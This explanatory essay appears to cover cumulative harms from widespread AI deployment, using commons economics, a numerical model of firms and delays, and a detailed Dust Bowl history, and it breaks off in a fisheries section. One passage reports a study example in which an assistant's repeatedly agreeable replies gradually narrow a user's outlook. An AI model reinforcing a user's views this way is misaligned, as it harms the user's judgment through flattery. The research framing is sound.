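# Governing harms that build up from many individually reasonable AI deployments

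## How individually reasonable choices add up to a shared harm

Cumulative harm is damage that becomes serious only as the sum of many acts, each of which does little harm alone. Soil erosion, the decline of fish stocks and the spread of antibiotic resistance are standard cases. The people involved mostly act sensibly (a farmer ploughs a field, a doctor treats an infection), and no single act explains the loss. Now that many firms, public bodies and individuals use artificial intelligence, researchers have begun to ask whether AI can do damage in the same way, and what anyone could do about it. Here the individual act is a deployment, meaning one person's or organisation's decision to use an AI system for a particular purpose. For example, a publisher might have an AI system draft its letters to authors, or a student might use one to write job applications.

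The idea is older than AI, and US environmental regulations reflected it for decades. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. From 1978, regulations under the act required agencies to consider a project's effects together with those of other past, present and foreseeable actions, whoever undertook them. The Council on Environmental Quality deleted that requirement in 2020, arguing that it drew agencies' effort away from the most significant effects. The Council's *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations Revisions* (2022) restored it and stated that such effects can result from "individually minor but collectively significant actions". The Council's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) struck all of these regulations from the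 federal code because the Council concluded that it lacked the authority to bind other agencies; it did not reconsider their substance. The Department of the Interior dropped its own requirement for cumulative analysis in February 2026, according to Columbia Law School's *DOI Announces Major Rescission of NEPA Regulations* (2026).

### Misuse, accidents and defects

In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) observed that analysts usually sorted the risks into misuse, where someone uses AI to do wrong, such as forging a video for a fraud, and accidents, where a system behaves in a way nobody intended, such as a self-driving car misreading the road and hitting someone. In both cases, changing one agent's behaviour could greatly reduce the chance of harm, for instance by cutting off the fraudster's access or making an engineer more careful. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted to add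 a structural perspective for situations where the risk would stay about the same even if one agent behaved differently, because the surrounding incentives push everyone the same way. They suggested that, similarly, it may be more useful to ask why a slope was so steep than what set off the avalanche.

Cumulative harm is one kind of structural risk. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's leading example of structural risk, nuclear deterrence, is of a different kind. AI that helps a state find its rival's submarines could tempt either side to strike first in a crisis, but that risk doesn't build up from many small acts.

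A defect in one widely used system is easy to confuse with cumulative harm, because the losses from a defect also add up. Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects one qualified applicant in fifty, and a thousand employers use it. The total is large, and each employer sees little of it. But the developer can stop the losses everywhere by correcting the tool once. One way to tell the cases apart is to ask whether the damage would still build up if every system worked exactly as designed and every user meant well. If it would, it is a cumulative harm.

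The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts risks into misuse, malfunctions and "systemic risks" that arise from widespread deployment, but notes that a single risk may cut across these categories. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the example of a fatal Uber self-driving car crash in 2018, which appeared to be an accident but had competitive pressure behind it. The car detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars.

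*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) uses a related term, "accumulative AI risk", for risk that develops through the repetition, ordering, persistence or feedback of people's interactions with AI. The paper also considers harms across many deployments, but its main illustration is one person who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that others cannot be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and acceptable, but over many sessions the person may find alternatives harder to consider. The company that runs the assistant may hold a record of all these exchanges, whereas probably nobody holds such a record when the acts belong to thousands of separate organisations. Li and colleagues add that accumulated effects may contribute to a later catastrophe, which other writers discuss as accumulative existential risk. They use the comparison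 with social media only as a way to identify mechanisms to investigate, and they do not assume that repeated AI use is harmful.

### Externalities, commons and small decisions

In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit to people who took no part in the decision that caused it. A household that heats with a wood stove saves money, but its neighbours breathe a little of the smoke. Helbling (2010), in *What Are Externalities?*, notes that such side effects are sometimes tiny and become a problem when they are large. For cumulative harm, the result of that test depends on whether one applies it to each act or to their combined effect. An inspector who judged each stove separately would find nothing worth regulating, even though two thousand stoves in a valley on a windless night can make the air dangerous for people with asthma, some of whom own stoves.

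Smoke clears with the next wind, but damage lasts longer when it depletes a shared stock, which is something many people depend on and can use up, such as soil, fish, working antibiotics, or the time of people who review scientific papers. Some shared stocks are common-pool resources, meaning it is hard to exclude users and each use leaves less for others. In a village where every house has its own well, for example, each bucket of groundwater lowers the water table a little for everyone, and no villager can easily stop a neighbour from pumping. Reviewers' time is less exposed to overuse because a journal can refuse submissions or charge for them.

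Hardin (1968), in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, gave the most famous account of the problem of open access. On a pasture open to all, a herdsman who adds an animal gets all the proceeds from it but bears only a small part of the overgrazing. Each herdsman therefore keeps adding animals, and eventually the pasture fails. Hardin allowed that the arrangement might work well enough for centuries, while war, poaching and disease kept the numbers of people and animals below what the land could carry. The outcome can therefore turn bad even if the herdsmen's habits stay the same. Hardin thought this was inevitable once numbers rose, though Ostrom, in *Beyond Markets and States*, reported experiments in which people overharvested less as soon as they could talk to one another.

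In his 1966 essay "The Tyranny of Small Decisions", the Cornell economist Alfred Kahn described a different route to a loss that nobody wanted. His example was the passenger railway that served Ithaca, New York, whose story is retold in Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016). The train was the only reliable way to reach the town in all weathers, but it was slow and uncomfortable, so people went by car, bus or air when they could. The line did not earn enough, and in May 1959 the railway closed it, to the dismay of the commuters. Travellers had only been choosing how to make single trips, and none of those choices could plausibly have endangered the line, but the railway had to make one large choice about whether to keep the service. Kahn's general point was that if a hundred consumers each choose x, and the market responds with a decision X that is a hundred times as large, those consumers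 would not necessarily have voted for X.

The Ithaca railway closed because too few people used it, whereas Hardin's pasture was ruined by overuse. In both cases, people's separate choices determined the overall outcome, but they never got to decide on that outcome directly. Kahn proposed asking residents how much they would pledge each year, in prepaid tickets, to keep the trains. To the extent that the pledges exceeded what residents actually spent, the closure was a market failure. But Kahn's evidence on this point was introspective, and people find it easy to pledge money that nobody will collect. The case therefore explains the mechanism well but is weak evidence of how much Ithaca lost.

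The ecologist William Odum later found the same pattern in landscapes, which he described in *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions* (1982). He wrote that almost half of the marshland along the coasts of Connecticut and Massachusetts disappeared between 1950 and 1970 through hundreds of conversions of small tracts. No one planned it, and Odum thought the public would probably have chosen preservation if anyone had asked. In the Florida Everglades, each small decision added one more drainage canal, road, retirement village, or well for Miami. Together, these decisions worsened droughts and encouraged destructive fires, which nobody had intended, and Odum saw no clear way to reverse these effects. He had doubts even about the apparent remedy of strengthening the higher authorities that can consider a whole region, because such authorities get tangled in their own procedures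 and leave decisions to lower levels by default, and because politicians find it easier to rule on one tract of land than on a regional plan.

### The incentive: a thousand firms

Suppose that each of 1,000 firms can deploy an AI system. Each deployment earns the firm 10 units but does 30 units of damage to something all the firms depend on, and the damage falls evenly on all 1,000. A firm that deploys bears only 30/1,000 = 0.03 units of the damage it causes, so it gains 9.97 units whatever the other firms do. With such a strong incentive, all of them deploy. Each firm then earns 10 units but bears 1,000 × 0.03 = 30 units of damage, which leaves it 20 units worse off than if no firm had deployed.

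None of the firms has made a mistake. When every firm deploys, a firm ends up at −20. If it alone withdraws, it gives up 10 and avoids only 0.03 of the harm, which leaves it at −29.97. Even if its managers understand this whole calculation, better information alone gives them no reason to stop.

In the early stages, a survey of adopters would also miss the harm, because adopters are still making a profit. When 100 firms have deployed, each of them has earned 10 and lost 3, for a profit of 7. The other 900 have lost 3 each, and the group as a whole is down 2,000. Adopters stay in profit until 333 firms have deployed, even though every deployment, including the first, costs the group 20 more than it brings in.

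The problem arises because the damage is spread across many firms. If one owner held all 1,000 firms, that owner would bear the full damage of 30 for a gain of 10, and would not deploy. If two firms shared the damage, each would bear 15 of the damage it caused and would also decline. With four firms, each would bear only 7.5, which is less than the gain of 10, so each would have an incentive to deploy.

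Several economic models from 2026 apply this structure to AI. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models a security breach that spreads beyond the firm whose AI system let the attacker in. The firm prefers a level of deployment at least as high as the level that would be best for society. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) models how AI assistance may weaken people's capacity to handle unfamiliar problems. Private decision-makers in the model value that capacity, but less than society does, so they adopt too much AI. At the level of use that is best for them, the benefit of slightly more use exactly offsets the lost capacity as they value it. Society gives the same loss more weight, so it would gain from slightly less use. The best level need not be zero, and moderate use can leave both the private user and society better off.

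*Cognitive Debt* (2026) adds rivalry. As others adopt AI, the expected standard of performance rises, and anyone who holds back is penalized for falling short. All the agents in the model would prefer less AI use overall, but each still has a reason to keep its own use high. Among the thousand firms, this would mean that part of the 10 only avoids a loss that the other firms' deployments created. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) describes a related mechanism, in which automation that is profitable for each firm erodes the consumer demand that all firms need. Both are theoretical models that show what follows if the spillover exists. Only measurement can show whether it does and how large it is.

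### The delay: damage that builds up over years

The thousand firms decide once and feel the result at once. Most shared stocks run down slowly, which creates a separate difficulty even for a government that is ready to act. Let S(t) be the damage after t years, starting from S(0) = 0. Each year use adds 5, and 5% of the existing damage heals:

S(t+1) = 0.95 S(t) + 5

Damage is 5 after one year, 9.75 after two and 22.6 after five. If use continued, damage would level off at 100, where the yearly healing (5% of 100) equals the yearly addition. Suppose there is a threshold at 60, beyond which the system changes sharply or cannot easily recover. If use stops after 17 years, damage peaks at 58.2 and then declines, but one more year of use brings it to 60.3, past the threshold.

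No one can stop use in the year they first see a problem. The response lag is the time from damage occurring to a remedy taking effect, and it includes the time to notice, to decide and to act. With a response lag of 12 years, a stop in year 17 has to rest on the state of things in year 5. Waiting has these results:

| State that prompts the response | Damage at that time | Year in which use stops | Peak damage |
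|---|---|---|---|
| Year 5 | 22.6 | 17 | 58.2 |
| Year 6 | 26.5 | 18 | 60.3 |
| Year 10 | 40.1 | 22 | 67.6 |
| Year 18 | 60.3 | 30 | 78.5 |

A government that waits for damage to cross the threshold as proof (the last row) overshoots it by almost a third. Yet the evidence in year 5 looks weak, because damage is little more than a third of the way to the threshold and its yearly growth has slowed from 5 to about 4.1. An observer could correctly report that the trend is flattening, but it is flattening towards 100.

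Even the figure of 22.6 depends on someone having recorded a baseline, the earlier condition against which the change is measured. A leading indicator, a measurement that moves before the harm becomes obvious, can help people notice sooner. They can also decide sooner if they have a trigger rule, an advance commitment to take a stated action when an indicator reaches a stated level. In this example, a trigger at 20 would start the response in year 5, just in time, and a trigger at 25 would start it a year too late. If argument normally took 5 of the 12 years and a trigger rule removed them, the response could wait until year 10, when damage is 40.1 and much harder to dispute.

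### When the total gives no reason to restrict use

Both calculations depend on their assumptions, and for many uses of AI the assumptions may fail.

Damage that heals fast may never reach the threshold of 60. If half of it healed each year instead of 5%, it would never exceed 10. In general, damage levels off at the yearly addition divided by the share that heals each year, so with an addition of 5, any healing rate above about 8.3% a year keeps it below the threshold. The same formula shows that a complete stop is often unnecessary. With healing at 5%, cutting the yearly addition from 5 to 3 at the outset would also keep damage from ever reaching the threshold.

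If there is no threshold, delay still does harm, since people live with more damage for longer, but a late remedy works. After a stop in year 30, the damage would fall by half, from 78.5, in about 14 years. The argument for acting on limited evidence in year 5 is then much weaker, and waiting for better data may be wiser. In practice, people rarely know in advance whether a threshold exists or where it lies, which is why much of the disagreement about early action is about those two questions.

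Or the gains may exceed the total cost. If each of the thousand firms earned 40 from a deployment that did 30 of damage, all would deploy and each would end 10 better off. The damage would be just as large as before, and it would be no reason to restrict use. This case is easy to overlook, because a report that adds up only the harm looks the same whether the gain is 10 or 40. Lowering the damage can have the same effect as raising the gain, and *The Security Cost of Intelligence* accordingly asks whether policy can reduce the losses that make deployment costly, as well as whether to restrict deployment. (If the damage fell on people outside the 1,000 firms, a favourable total would still leave open whether the firms owe them something.)

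Mixed cases are probably the most common. Suppose 400 firms gain 50 each and the other 600 gain 10. If all deploy, the group gains 26,000 but suffers damage of 30,000, a net loss of 4,000. If only the 400 deploy, the group gains 20,000 and suffers damage of 12,000, a net gain of 8,000. A ban would prevent that net gain. A good rule would have to separate the valuable uses from the marginal ones, which is hard for a regulator who cannot see each firm's gain.

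### Four questions for any case

Whether a given use of AI fits this pattern, and whether anyone can do something about it, depends on the answers to four questions.

- What is depleted? A claim of cumulative harm needs a named stock, some idea of how fast it recovers, and a reason to believe that ordinary use runs it down. In Ithaca it was the revenue that kept the trains running. "Trust" or "society" is too vague to measure.
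- Who notices? The users may be the last to know, like the first few hundred firms, which are still in profit. Li and colleagues give three reasons why accumulating harms escape attention: no single event makes them vivid, other causes are at work at the same time, and measuring them requires choices about outcome, duration and baseline.
- How late? The useful comparison is between the response lag and the time left before a threshold, if there is one. A lag of 12 years is harmless in a system that heals within months.
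- Who can act on the total? Courts and regulators usually start from an identifiable actor. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which deals with AI agents that place orders and take other actions on a company's behalf, puts the condition plainly: "An externality can be internalised only if it can be traced to an actor." For cumulative harm tracing may not be enough. An investigator could identify all 1,000 firms and find that each contributed a thousandth of the damage, and that no firm could have prevented it alone. Someone would still need the authority to set a limit for all of them together.

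## Soil erosion on the Great Plains and the conservation districts

In the 1930s the United States tried to create an authority of this kind for soil. Settlers had covered much of the Great Plains, the dry grassland between Texas and the Canadian border, with small wheat farms. Drought began in the north in 1930, spread south and lasted in places until 1940. Wind carried soil off the dry, ploughed fields in storms that could stretch for hundreds of miles. The episode became known as the Dust Bowl.

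The government's main institutional response was the soil conservation district, a local body through which farmers could vote for rules that bound all of them. By 1969 more than 3,000 districts covered 99% of American farms and ranches. Droughts returned in the 1950s and 1970s without comparable erosion. It is unclear how much the districts contributed to this, because they hardly ever used their power to impose rules and several other things changed on the Plains in the same years.

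### How one bare field ruins the next

*Small Farms, Externalities, and the Dust Bowl of the 1930s* (Hansen and Libecap, 2003) describes three ways that wind moves soil, depending on the size of the grain. In suspension, particles less than 0.1 mm across rise high into the air as dust and can travel hundreds of miles. In saltation, grains of 0.1 to 0.5 mm hop along the surface. In creep, grains of 0.5 to 1 mm roll along the ground. Saltation accounts for 50–80% of the soil that moves, creep for 7–25% and suspension for 3–40%.

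The dust carried away the most fertile part of the soil. Samples that had blown 500 miles from Texas to Iowa contained ten times as much organic matter as the soil left behind. But the heavier grains did more of the damage to neighbouring farms. They broke up the surface crust and exposed more soil to the wind, so the erosion grew as it spread. Sand buried crops in drifts up to 40 feet high.

Farmers could protect their soil with strip fallow, which meant leaving alternate bands of a field unplanted, at right angles to the wind and usually covered with the stubble of the last wheat crop. The stubble slowed the wind near the ground, and the unplanted soil stored moisture. Foot-high stubble sheltered over 300 feet of heavy clay loam but only about 20 feet of very sandy soil, so a sandy field might need many strips. Officials recommended keeping a third to a half of all cropland fallow, which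 meant giving up that much of the year's planting.

If the field upwind was bare, its sand drifted over the boundary, buried the first strip, then spread to the next. The farmer who had made the strips lost the income from them and got little protection. The Farm Security Administration, a federal agency that lent to poor farmers, said in 1937, "One man cannot stop the dust from blowing but one man can start it."

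This is a worse incentive than the one in the example of the thousand firms. Each of those firms gained the same 9.97 units by deploying, whatever the others did. On the Plains, protecting a field benefited its farmer less as more neighbours left theirs bare, so each farmer who gave up on strips left the neighbours with less reason to keep theirs. It also follows that fields upwind of many others mattered far more than the rest.

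Farmers could cause this erosion without being careless. Some deliberately pulverised the top layer of soil to create a dry "dust mulch" that slowed evaporation from the soil beneath. Oklahoma State University's *Wind Erosion* notes that the method worked in some cases. During the drought, however, it left the surface easily blown away.

### Farms of 160 acres, erosion across 50,000

Hansen and Libecap argue that farmers left so much land exposed in the 1930s because their farms were too small. The Homestead Act, under which the government gave land to settlers, had limited claims to between 160 and 320 acres. Most agricultural economists of the time thought the right size for production was about 1,280 acres. Controlling wind erosion meant managing all the cultivated land in an area of similar soil and terrain, which came to between 50,000 and 500,000 acres or more. The smallest such area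 would contain about 156 farms of 320 acres, and the largest would contain more than 3,000 farms of 160 acres. Even if every farm had been 1,280 acres, between 39 and 390 farmers would have had to act together.

Farm size still affected what each farmer did. A square farm of 160 acres is half a mile across, so sand from its fields soon blows onto a neighbour's land. A square farm of 1,500 acres is about a mile and a half across, so more of the sand from its bare fields lands on its own crops. Its owner has a stronger reason to keep the soil from blowing away, and can also better afford to leave land unplanted.

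The farm-level evidence is limited but points this way. In a 1936 survey of 263 farms in North Dakota, farms of 240 acres or less kept 9% of their cropland fallow and those above 2,050 acres kept 22%. The share did not rise steadily with farm size, since farms of 241 to 400 acres kept 15% fallow and farms of 561 to 880 acres only 11%.

For a broader test, Hansen and Libecap used the agricultural census for Plains counties where crops took up at least 40% of farmland (252 counties in 1935). For each census year they estimated:

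f = a + b₁s + b₂s² + b₃d + e

Here f is the percentage of a county's cropland in fallow, s is its average farm size in acres, d is the standard deviation of farm size (how much sizes varied), and e is the unexplained remainder. The squared term lets the effect of size level off. The term in d tests whether small farms discouraged the larger ones around them. For 1935 the estimates were b₁ = 0.062, b₂ = −0.00002 and b₃ = −0.026, all significant at the 1% level. Near the average size, another 100 acres was associated with about 4 more percentage points of fallow, and counties where farm sizes varied more had less fallow.

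| Average farm size, 1935 | Estimated fallow share |
|---|---|
| 512 acres (the mean) | 14% |
| 758 acres (one standard deviation above the mean) | 24% |
| 1,526 acres (where the estimated effect of size stops) | 36% |

Dry counties may have both large farms and a lot of fallow, because fallow stores water. Hansen and Libecap therefore also compared each county with itself between 1930 and 1964, and found a smaller effect of farm size. Going from 512 to 1,526 acres adds about 15 percentage points of fallow by this estimate, compared with 22 by the 1935 estimate.

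Farm size also cannot explain all the changes over time. Between 1930 and 1935 the average fallow share rose from 5% to 14%, while the average farm shrank from 557 acres to 512. The census counted idle land as fallow in those years, and from 1933 the government paid farmers to plant less, so some of the land counted as fallow in 1935 was probably left unplanted for reasons other than protecting soil.

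The second half of the argument links cultivation to erosion. Hansen and Libecap graded each county from 0 (no wind erosion) to 3 (severe) using federal maps from 1934. They related the grade to the share of farmland under cultivation, allowing for rainfall, wind speed and sandiness. The predicted probability of severe erosion was 0.26 in a county with the average share, 65.7%, and 0.58 in a county with all its farmland under cultivation. Full cultivation is an extreme case, more than two standard deviations above the average share, although a family on a very small homestead might well have ploughed everything.

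Together, the two results suggest that larger farms would have reduced erosion a good deal but would not have prevented the Dust Bowl. About two-thirds of farmland was cropland, so raising the fallow share from 14% to 36% would have taken roughly 15% of all farmland out of cultivation. In the erosion model, reducing cultivation by that much from its average lowers the probability of severe erosion from 0.26 to 0.16.

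### From the first warnings to the model law

The leading campaigner against erosion was Hugh Hammond Bennett, a government soil scientist from North Carolina. According to Phelps's *A Vision of the New Deal Unfulfilled?* (2006), Bennett had seen erosion as a national problem since 1911. He published *Soil Erosion: A National Menace* in 1928. Farmers were hard to alarm because rain took soil in thin, even layers that nobody noticed, and the next ploughing erased the small gullies it cut.

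These warnings were early, but they were mostly about erosion by water. Bennett knew the South, where rain did the damage. *The Meaning of Moving Sand* (Uekötter 2015) reports that a regional erosion map Bennett prepared in 1933 did not include the future Dust Bowl. In February 1934 the Secretary of the Interior had to draw Bennett's attention to the soil blowing off the Dakotas. Four months later, while people on the southern Plains were praying for rain, Bennett was warning that heavy rain might ruin the region.

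In 1934 Bennett's new agency, the Soil Erosion Service, surveyed the country. It found that wind had damaged 65% of the Great Plains, 15% of it severely. The agency also began to set up demonstration areas, 79 in all and often larger than 30,000 acres, to show farmers what strip cropping and terraces could do. Few farmers copied them. Philip Glick, a lawyer at the Department of Agriculture, recalled that visitors went home wondering where they would find the money for the equipment. Some of the agency's own staff were also slow to adopt the methods. In August 1935 Bennett reprimanded a regional director in Kansas whose project had no strip cropping.

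In records from demonstration areas in four states, farmers who cooperated had 25% of their cultivated land in fallow or strips, compared with 14% for the others. At Dalhart, in the Texas Panhandle, the cooperating farms averaged 629 acres and the rest 418. The numbers are small, but they fit the argument about farm size.

Congress passed the Soil Conservation Act in 1935, after a dust storm darkened the sky over Washington while Bennett was testifying to a Senate committee. The act turned the agency into a permanent Soil Conservation Service. The service could not afford to treat every farm in the country as it had treated the demonstration areas, and federal lawyers expected the courts to rule that Congress had no power to create districts itself. So the department drafted a model law for the states, which President Roosevelt sent to their governors in February 1937. Twenty-seven states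 passed a version within a year, and every state had done so by 1947. The states had a strong incentive, because Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Agriculture, decided that after 1 July 1937 the service would do erosion-control work on private land only through legally constituted soil conservation associations.

The response therefore came at least seven years after the drought began, and later in places where farmers took time to form a district. Three districts in Montana date from 1942, 1946 and 1953, when the emergency was already over. *The Enduring Impact of the American Dust Bowl* (Hornbeck, 2012) dates the end of the emergency to 1938.

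### What the model law allowed

Under USDA's *A Standard State Soil Conservation Districts Law*, any 25 occupiers of land in an area, including tenants, could petition a state committee to create a district. The committee held a hearing and decided whether the area needed one. It then drew a boundary, which could cross county lines, after considering soils, terrain, watersheds and the spread of erosion. The occupiers then voted. Creating the district required a majority of the votes cast, but the committee could still refuse if it thought the district unworkable, for instance because turnout was low or the farmers were too poor. Five unpaid supervisors ran each district, three elected and two chosen by the committee for their expertise. After five years, 25 occupiers could petition for a vote on closing the district.

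The law gave districts two kinds of power. One kind, project powers, let them carry out research, lend machinery, supply seed and do conservation work on any land whose occupier agreed. In return for help, a district could require a farmer to sign a lasting agreement about how to use the land. Districts could not levy taxes or issue bonds, because the drafters thought farmland already bore too much tax and many of the farms in question would never pay. The districts therefore depended on state and federal money.

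The supervisors could use their regulatory powers to propose land-use rules for everyone. A rule could require terraces, strip cropping or a particular way of tilling, or order farmers to stop cultivating land that eroded too easily. A rule needed a majority in another vote of the occupiers, and the supervisors could decline to adopt it even if it won one. Rules could vary with soil or slope but had to treat land of the same class alike.

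A farmer who broke a rule faced a fine, and a district could also allow neighbours to sue for damages. To get a court order, the strongest measure, the supervisors had to argue that the breach was increasing erosion on the farmer's land and also interfering with erosion control on other people's land. This requirement limited court orders to cases with an externality. If the farmer ignored the order, the supervisors could go onto the land, do the work themselves and recover the cost with 5% interest, as a charge on the property. Glick, who helped draft the law, said in an interview that the drafters meant court orders only for the "key lands", without which the programme would fail. That target was sensible because the worst upwind fields mattered so much.

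Farmers could ask a three-member board of adjustment for an exemption in cases of "great practical difficulties or unnecessary hardship", and either side could take the board's decision to court. The exemption protected poor families but was also a weak point in the rules, because a household on 160 acres could plausibly claim hardship if told to leave a third of its land unplanted, and farms of that size were the least likely to use fallow.

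On paper, the law addressed who could limit the total damage. The people who caused the erosion and suffered from it would set the limit themselves, within a district drawn around the damage. Users of other shared resources, including those who deploy AI, could in principle do the same.

### How the districts used their powers

Hansen and Libecap credit the districts with solving the coordination problem. In their account, a district had the authority to force farmers to comply, the money to cover their costs, and a suitable size. Districts in Kansas covered roughly 250,000 to 600,000 acres in 1941. The size and the money are well documented, but the compulsion is not. Phelps found that by 1967 only one district in North Dakota, one in Oregon and several in Colorado had adopted any land-use regulations.

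Many states had never wanted conservation districts to regulate land use. Fifteen of the 48 withheld the regulatory power or soon repealed it. Others granted it with little intention of letting anyone use it, because until 1942 the Soil Conservation Service gave more money to states with stronger laws. Kentucky and three states at the centre of the Dust Bowl, Kansas, Oklahoma and Texas, required as much as 90% approval for a regulation. With a 90% threshold, slightly more than a tenth of the voters could block a limit on bare fields, and the farmers with bare fields might easily make up that tenth.

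Landowners faced some compulsion outside the model law. Kansas, Oklahoma and Texas had passed emergency laws in 1935 that let officials enter private land to stop soil from blowing and fine owners who did not comply, though Hansen and Libecap don't report how often officials used these powers. Uekötter mentions a court in Haskell County, Kansas, that gave farmers the right to work a neighbour's field themselves if its soil was blowing.

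Colorado went furthest, with at least 13 of its districts passing ordinances by 1945, including bans on ploughing up grassland. These targeted absentee owners who planted wheat on fragile land in the hope of a wet year. In 1945 the legislature set aside every ordinance that did not win the approval of 75% of the affected landowners within 45 days. Eight districts won that approval but rarely enforced the rules. Only the ordinances against blowing land had a lasting effect, because the legislature essentially extended them statewide in 1951.

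Phelps gives several reasons for this reluctance. The supervisors were mostly farmers, and few people want to take a neighbour to court. Requests for help used up the available staff and money. Glick also thought it would be unfair to punish farmers who were willing to comply but could not get the aid they needed. The votes that created districts are weak evidence that farmers wanted rules, because most of those in favour were probably voting for federal help. Turnout was also sometimes low. Switzerland County, Indiana, voted for its district by 1,357 to 52, but in Mills County, Iowa, only 173 of 1,729 eligible occupiers voted.

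The conservationist Aldo Leopold, writing about Wisconsin after a decade of districts, complained that no county had written any rules. He said farmers had adopted the practices that were "profitable anyhow" and ignored those that mainly benefited the community. If Leopold was right, the districts had not reduced the externality. Bennett had wanted legal compulsion in 1934 and was still gently arguing for it in 1947. His successor, Robert Salter, rejected compulsion in 1952 as Stalin's way of running agriculture.

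Conditional subsidies more likely explain why farmers changed their behaviour. From 1938 the Agricultural Adjustment Administration, which ran the federal farm payments, required recipients to use practices that prevented wind erosion. Farmers had to earn 30% of their payments through conservation, and they lost a dollar for every acre on which they did not use approved practices. In 1939, a farmer whose land had become a hazard to the neighbours was to get no conservation payment. These payments averaged $162 per applicant, a significant sum for a farm family. The conditions in effect charged farmers for the harm their erosion did to others, and they did not depend on a vote by the neighbours.

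Hansen and Libecap do not test this directly. They do not compare counties that had districts with counties that lacked them, and they can't separate the effect of the districts from that of the subsidies, because both arrived in the same few years. Their data also contain some evidence against the districts' effectiveness. Between 1940 and 1945, as districts were spreading, the average fallow share in the sample fell from 18% to 11%, with almost no change in farm size. The likely reason is wartime demand for food. Any gains the districts had made by 1940 did not last once planting became more valuable.

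### What ended the erosion

Hornbeck attributes the end of the Dust Bowl in 1938 to wetter weather and the plant cover that returned with it. Most conservation districts had barely started by then or did not yet exist. It is harder to explain why the drought of the 1950s raised so much less dust, since a government survey that Hansen and Libecap cite found it as severe or worse.

Better farming is probably part of the answer. Farmers had about 5% of their cropland in fallow when the first drought began and about 15% in 1950, even though the census had by then stopped counting idle land. This was still far below the recommended third. Farms had also grown. In the main crop counties, the share smaller than 500 acres fell from 71% in 1935 to 56% in 1950 and 42% in 1964.

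Irrigation and trees may also have helped. New irrigation systems became available in the 1950s, although they drew on groundwater, which is itself a common-pool resource. Li's *Protecting the Breadbasket with Trees?* studies the Great Plains Shelterbelt Project, which planted 220 million trees as windbreaks between 1935 and 1942. The Forest Service expected a new belt to take at least five years before it had any effect, so the trees came too late for the 1930s. They also could not protect the driest land further west, where seedlings would have died. Li finds that counties with more shelterbelts moved land from crops to pasture, which would have left less soil bare.

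Some researchers, of whom the historian Geoff Cunfer is the best known, think ploughing has been blamed too much for the Dust Bowl. If they are right, the calmer years that followed need less explanation. Cunfer's *Scaling the Dust Bowl* argues that New Deal reformers created the familiar story of farmers wrecking the grassland, and built into it a justification for their own programme. An earlier book by Cunfer emphasised severe weather and pointed out that broad patterns of land use on the Plains stayed much the same afterwards. Hornbeck (2009), a draft of the later article, gives the main objection, which is that broad categories such as "cropland" can hide the changes in fallowing and tillage that matter for wind erosion.

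Physical evidence supports Cunfer. Chepil, a soil scientist who ran the Department of Agriculture's wind erosion laboratory in Kansas, collected accounts of terrible dust storms in the 1890s, when farmers had ploughed virtually none of the southwest. Bolles and Forman (2018) point to sand dunes that began to move again in the 1930s, and to estimates that less than 30% of the Dust Bowl area was under cultivation. So drought and wind can raise a great deal of dust without ploughing, but this doesn't show that ploughing added little. Sand from a bare field damages land well beyond it, and Hansen and Libecap found worse erosion in the more heavily cultivated counties after allowing for rainfall. However, they compared counties in the same drought, so their results can't be used to estimate how much of the whole disaster the drought caused.

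Lee and Gill's *Multiple Causes of the Dust Bowl* concludes that natural and human causes most likely converged. The two may not be separate. In the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Land-cover changes likely intensified Dust Bowl drought*, researchers hypothesise that the change in land cover weakened the winds that bring moisture from the Gulf of Mexico. If so, part of the drought was itself a cumulative harm. *PSL Scientists Study Historic 'Dust Bowl' and Plains Droughts for Triggers*, from the US weather and ocean agency NOAA, instead attributes the start of the 1930s drought to random changes in the atmosphere, and the 1950s drought to sea temperatures. It also places the first mainly in the central and northern Plains and the second in the south, which makes the two decades less comparable than they appear.

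Most plausibly, drought started the disaster, bare fields made it much worse and rain stopped it. After that, some mixture of subsidies, larger farms, more fallow and irrigation made the Plains less vulnerable, but none of these studies can show how much each contributed. The districts' compulsory rules probably contributed least, because almost nobody used them.

### The losses that remained

By the 1940s, many parts of the Plains had lost more than three-quarters of their original topsoil. To measure the cost, Hornbeck compared counties within the same state that had looked alike before the 1930s but eroded to different degrees. Between 1930 and 1940, farmland value per acre fell by 30% in high-erosion counties and 17% in medium-erosion counties, relative to low-erosion counties. These figures compare counties, so they exclude any loss that all the counties shared.

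Land prices reflect the income that buyers expect from the land. If buyers had expected farmers to adapt, for example by turning wheat fields into pasture, land values would have fallen by a smaller percentage than revenues did. Hornbeck used this comparison, together with how long revenues stayed low, to estimate that farmers recovered less than 25% of the initial loss by changing what they did with the land. Farmers in the badly eroded counties moved little land from crops to pasture through the 1950s, apparently in part because they lacked access to capital. The counties adjusted mainly through people leaving or not moving in. *Dust Bowl Migrants*, a later study, finds only a modest effect on average wages in 1939, in contrast to the lasting damage to the land.

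The erosion never stopped completely. Uekötter cites a federal inventory for 2007 in which the southern Plains were losing 6.2 tons of soil an acre to wind each year, the highest rate of any major farming region in the country. The Soil Conservation Service put the average loss in the 1930s at 480 tons an acre. At the 2007 rate, wind would take about 77 years to remove that much.

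## Fisheries: how catches stay high while the stock falls

Nobody can count the fish in the sea, so people have to infer how many are left, and the easiest evidence to collect is the catch. In 1883 the biologist T. H. Huxley judged that the cod fishery, and probably all the other great sea fisheries, were inexhaustible because "nothing we do seriously affects the number of the fish" (quoted in Khetan, Hejjaji and Josephson, 2023, *Are we running out of fish?*). About a century later the cod fishery off Newfoundland collapsed, five years after government scientists had estimated that the stock could support larger catches.

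### The Gordon–Schaefer model

The standard model of overfishing combines work from the 1950s by the economist H. Scott Gordon and the biologist Milner Schaefer. Lindroos, in *One-player game*, sets out the equations. A stock of x tonnes grows each year by

F(x) = R x (1 − x/K)

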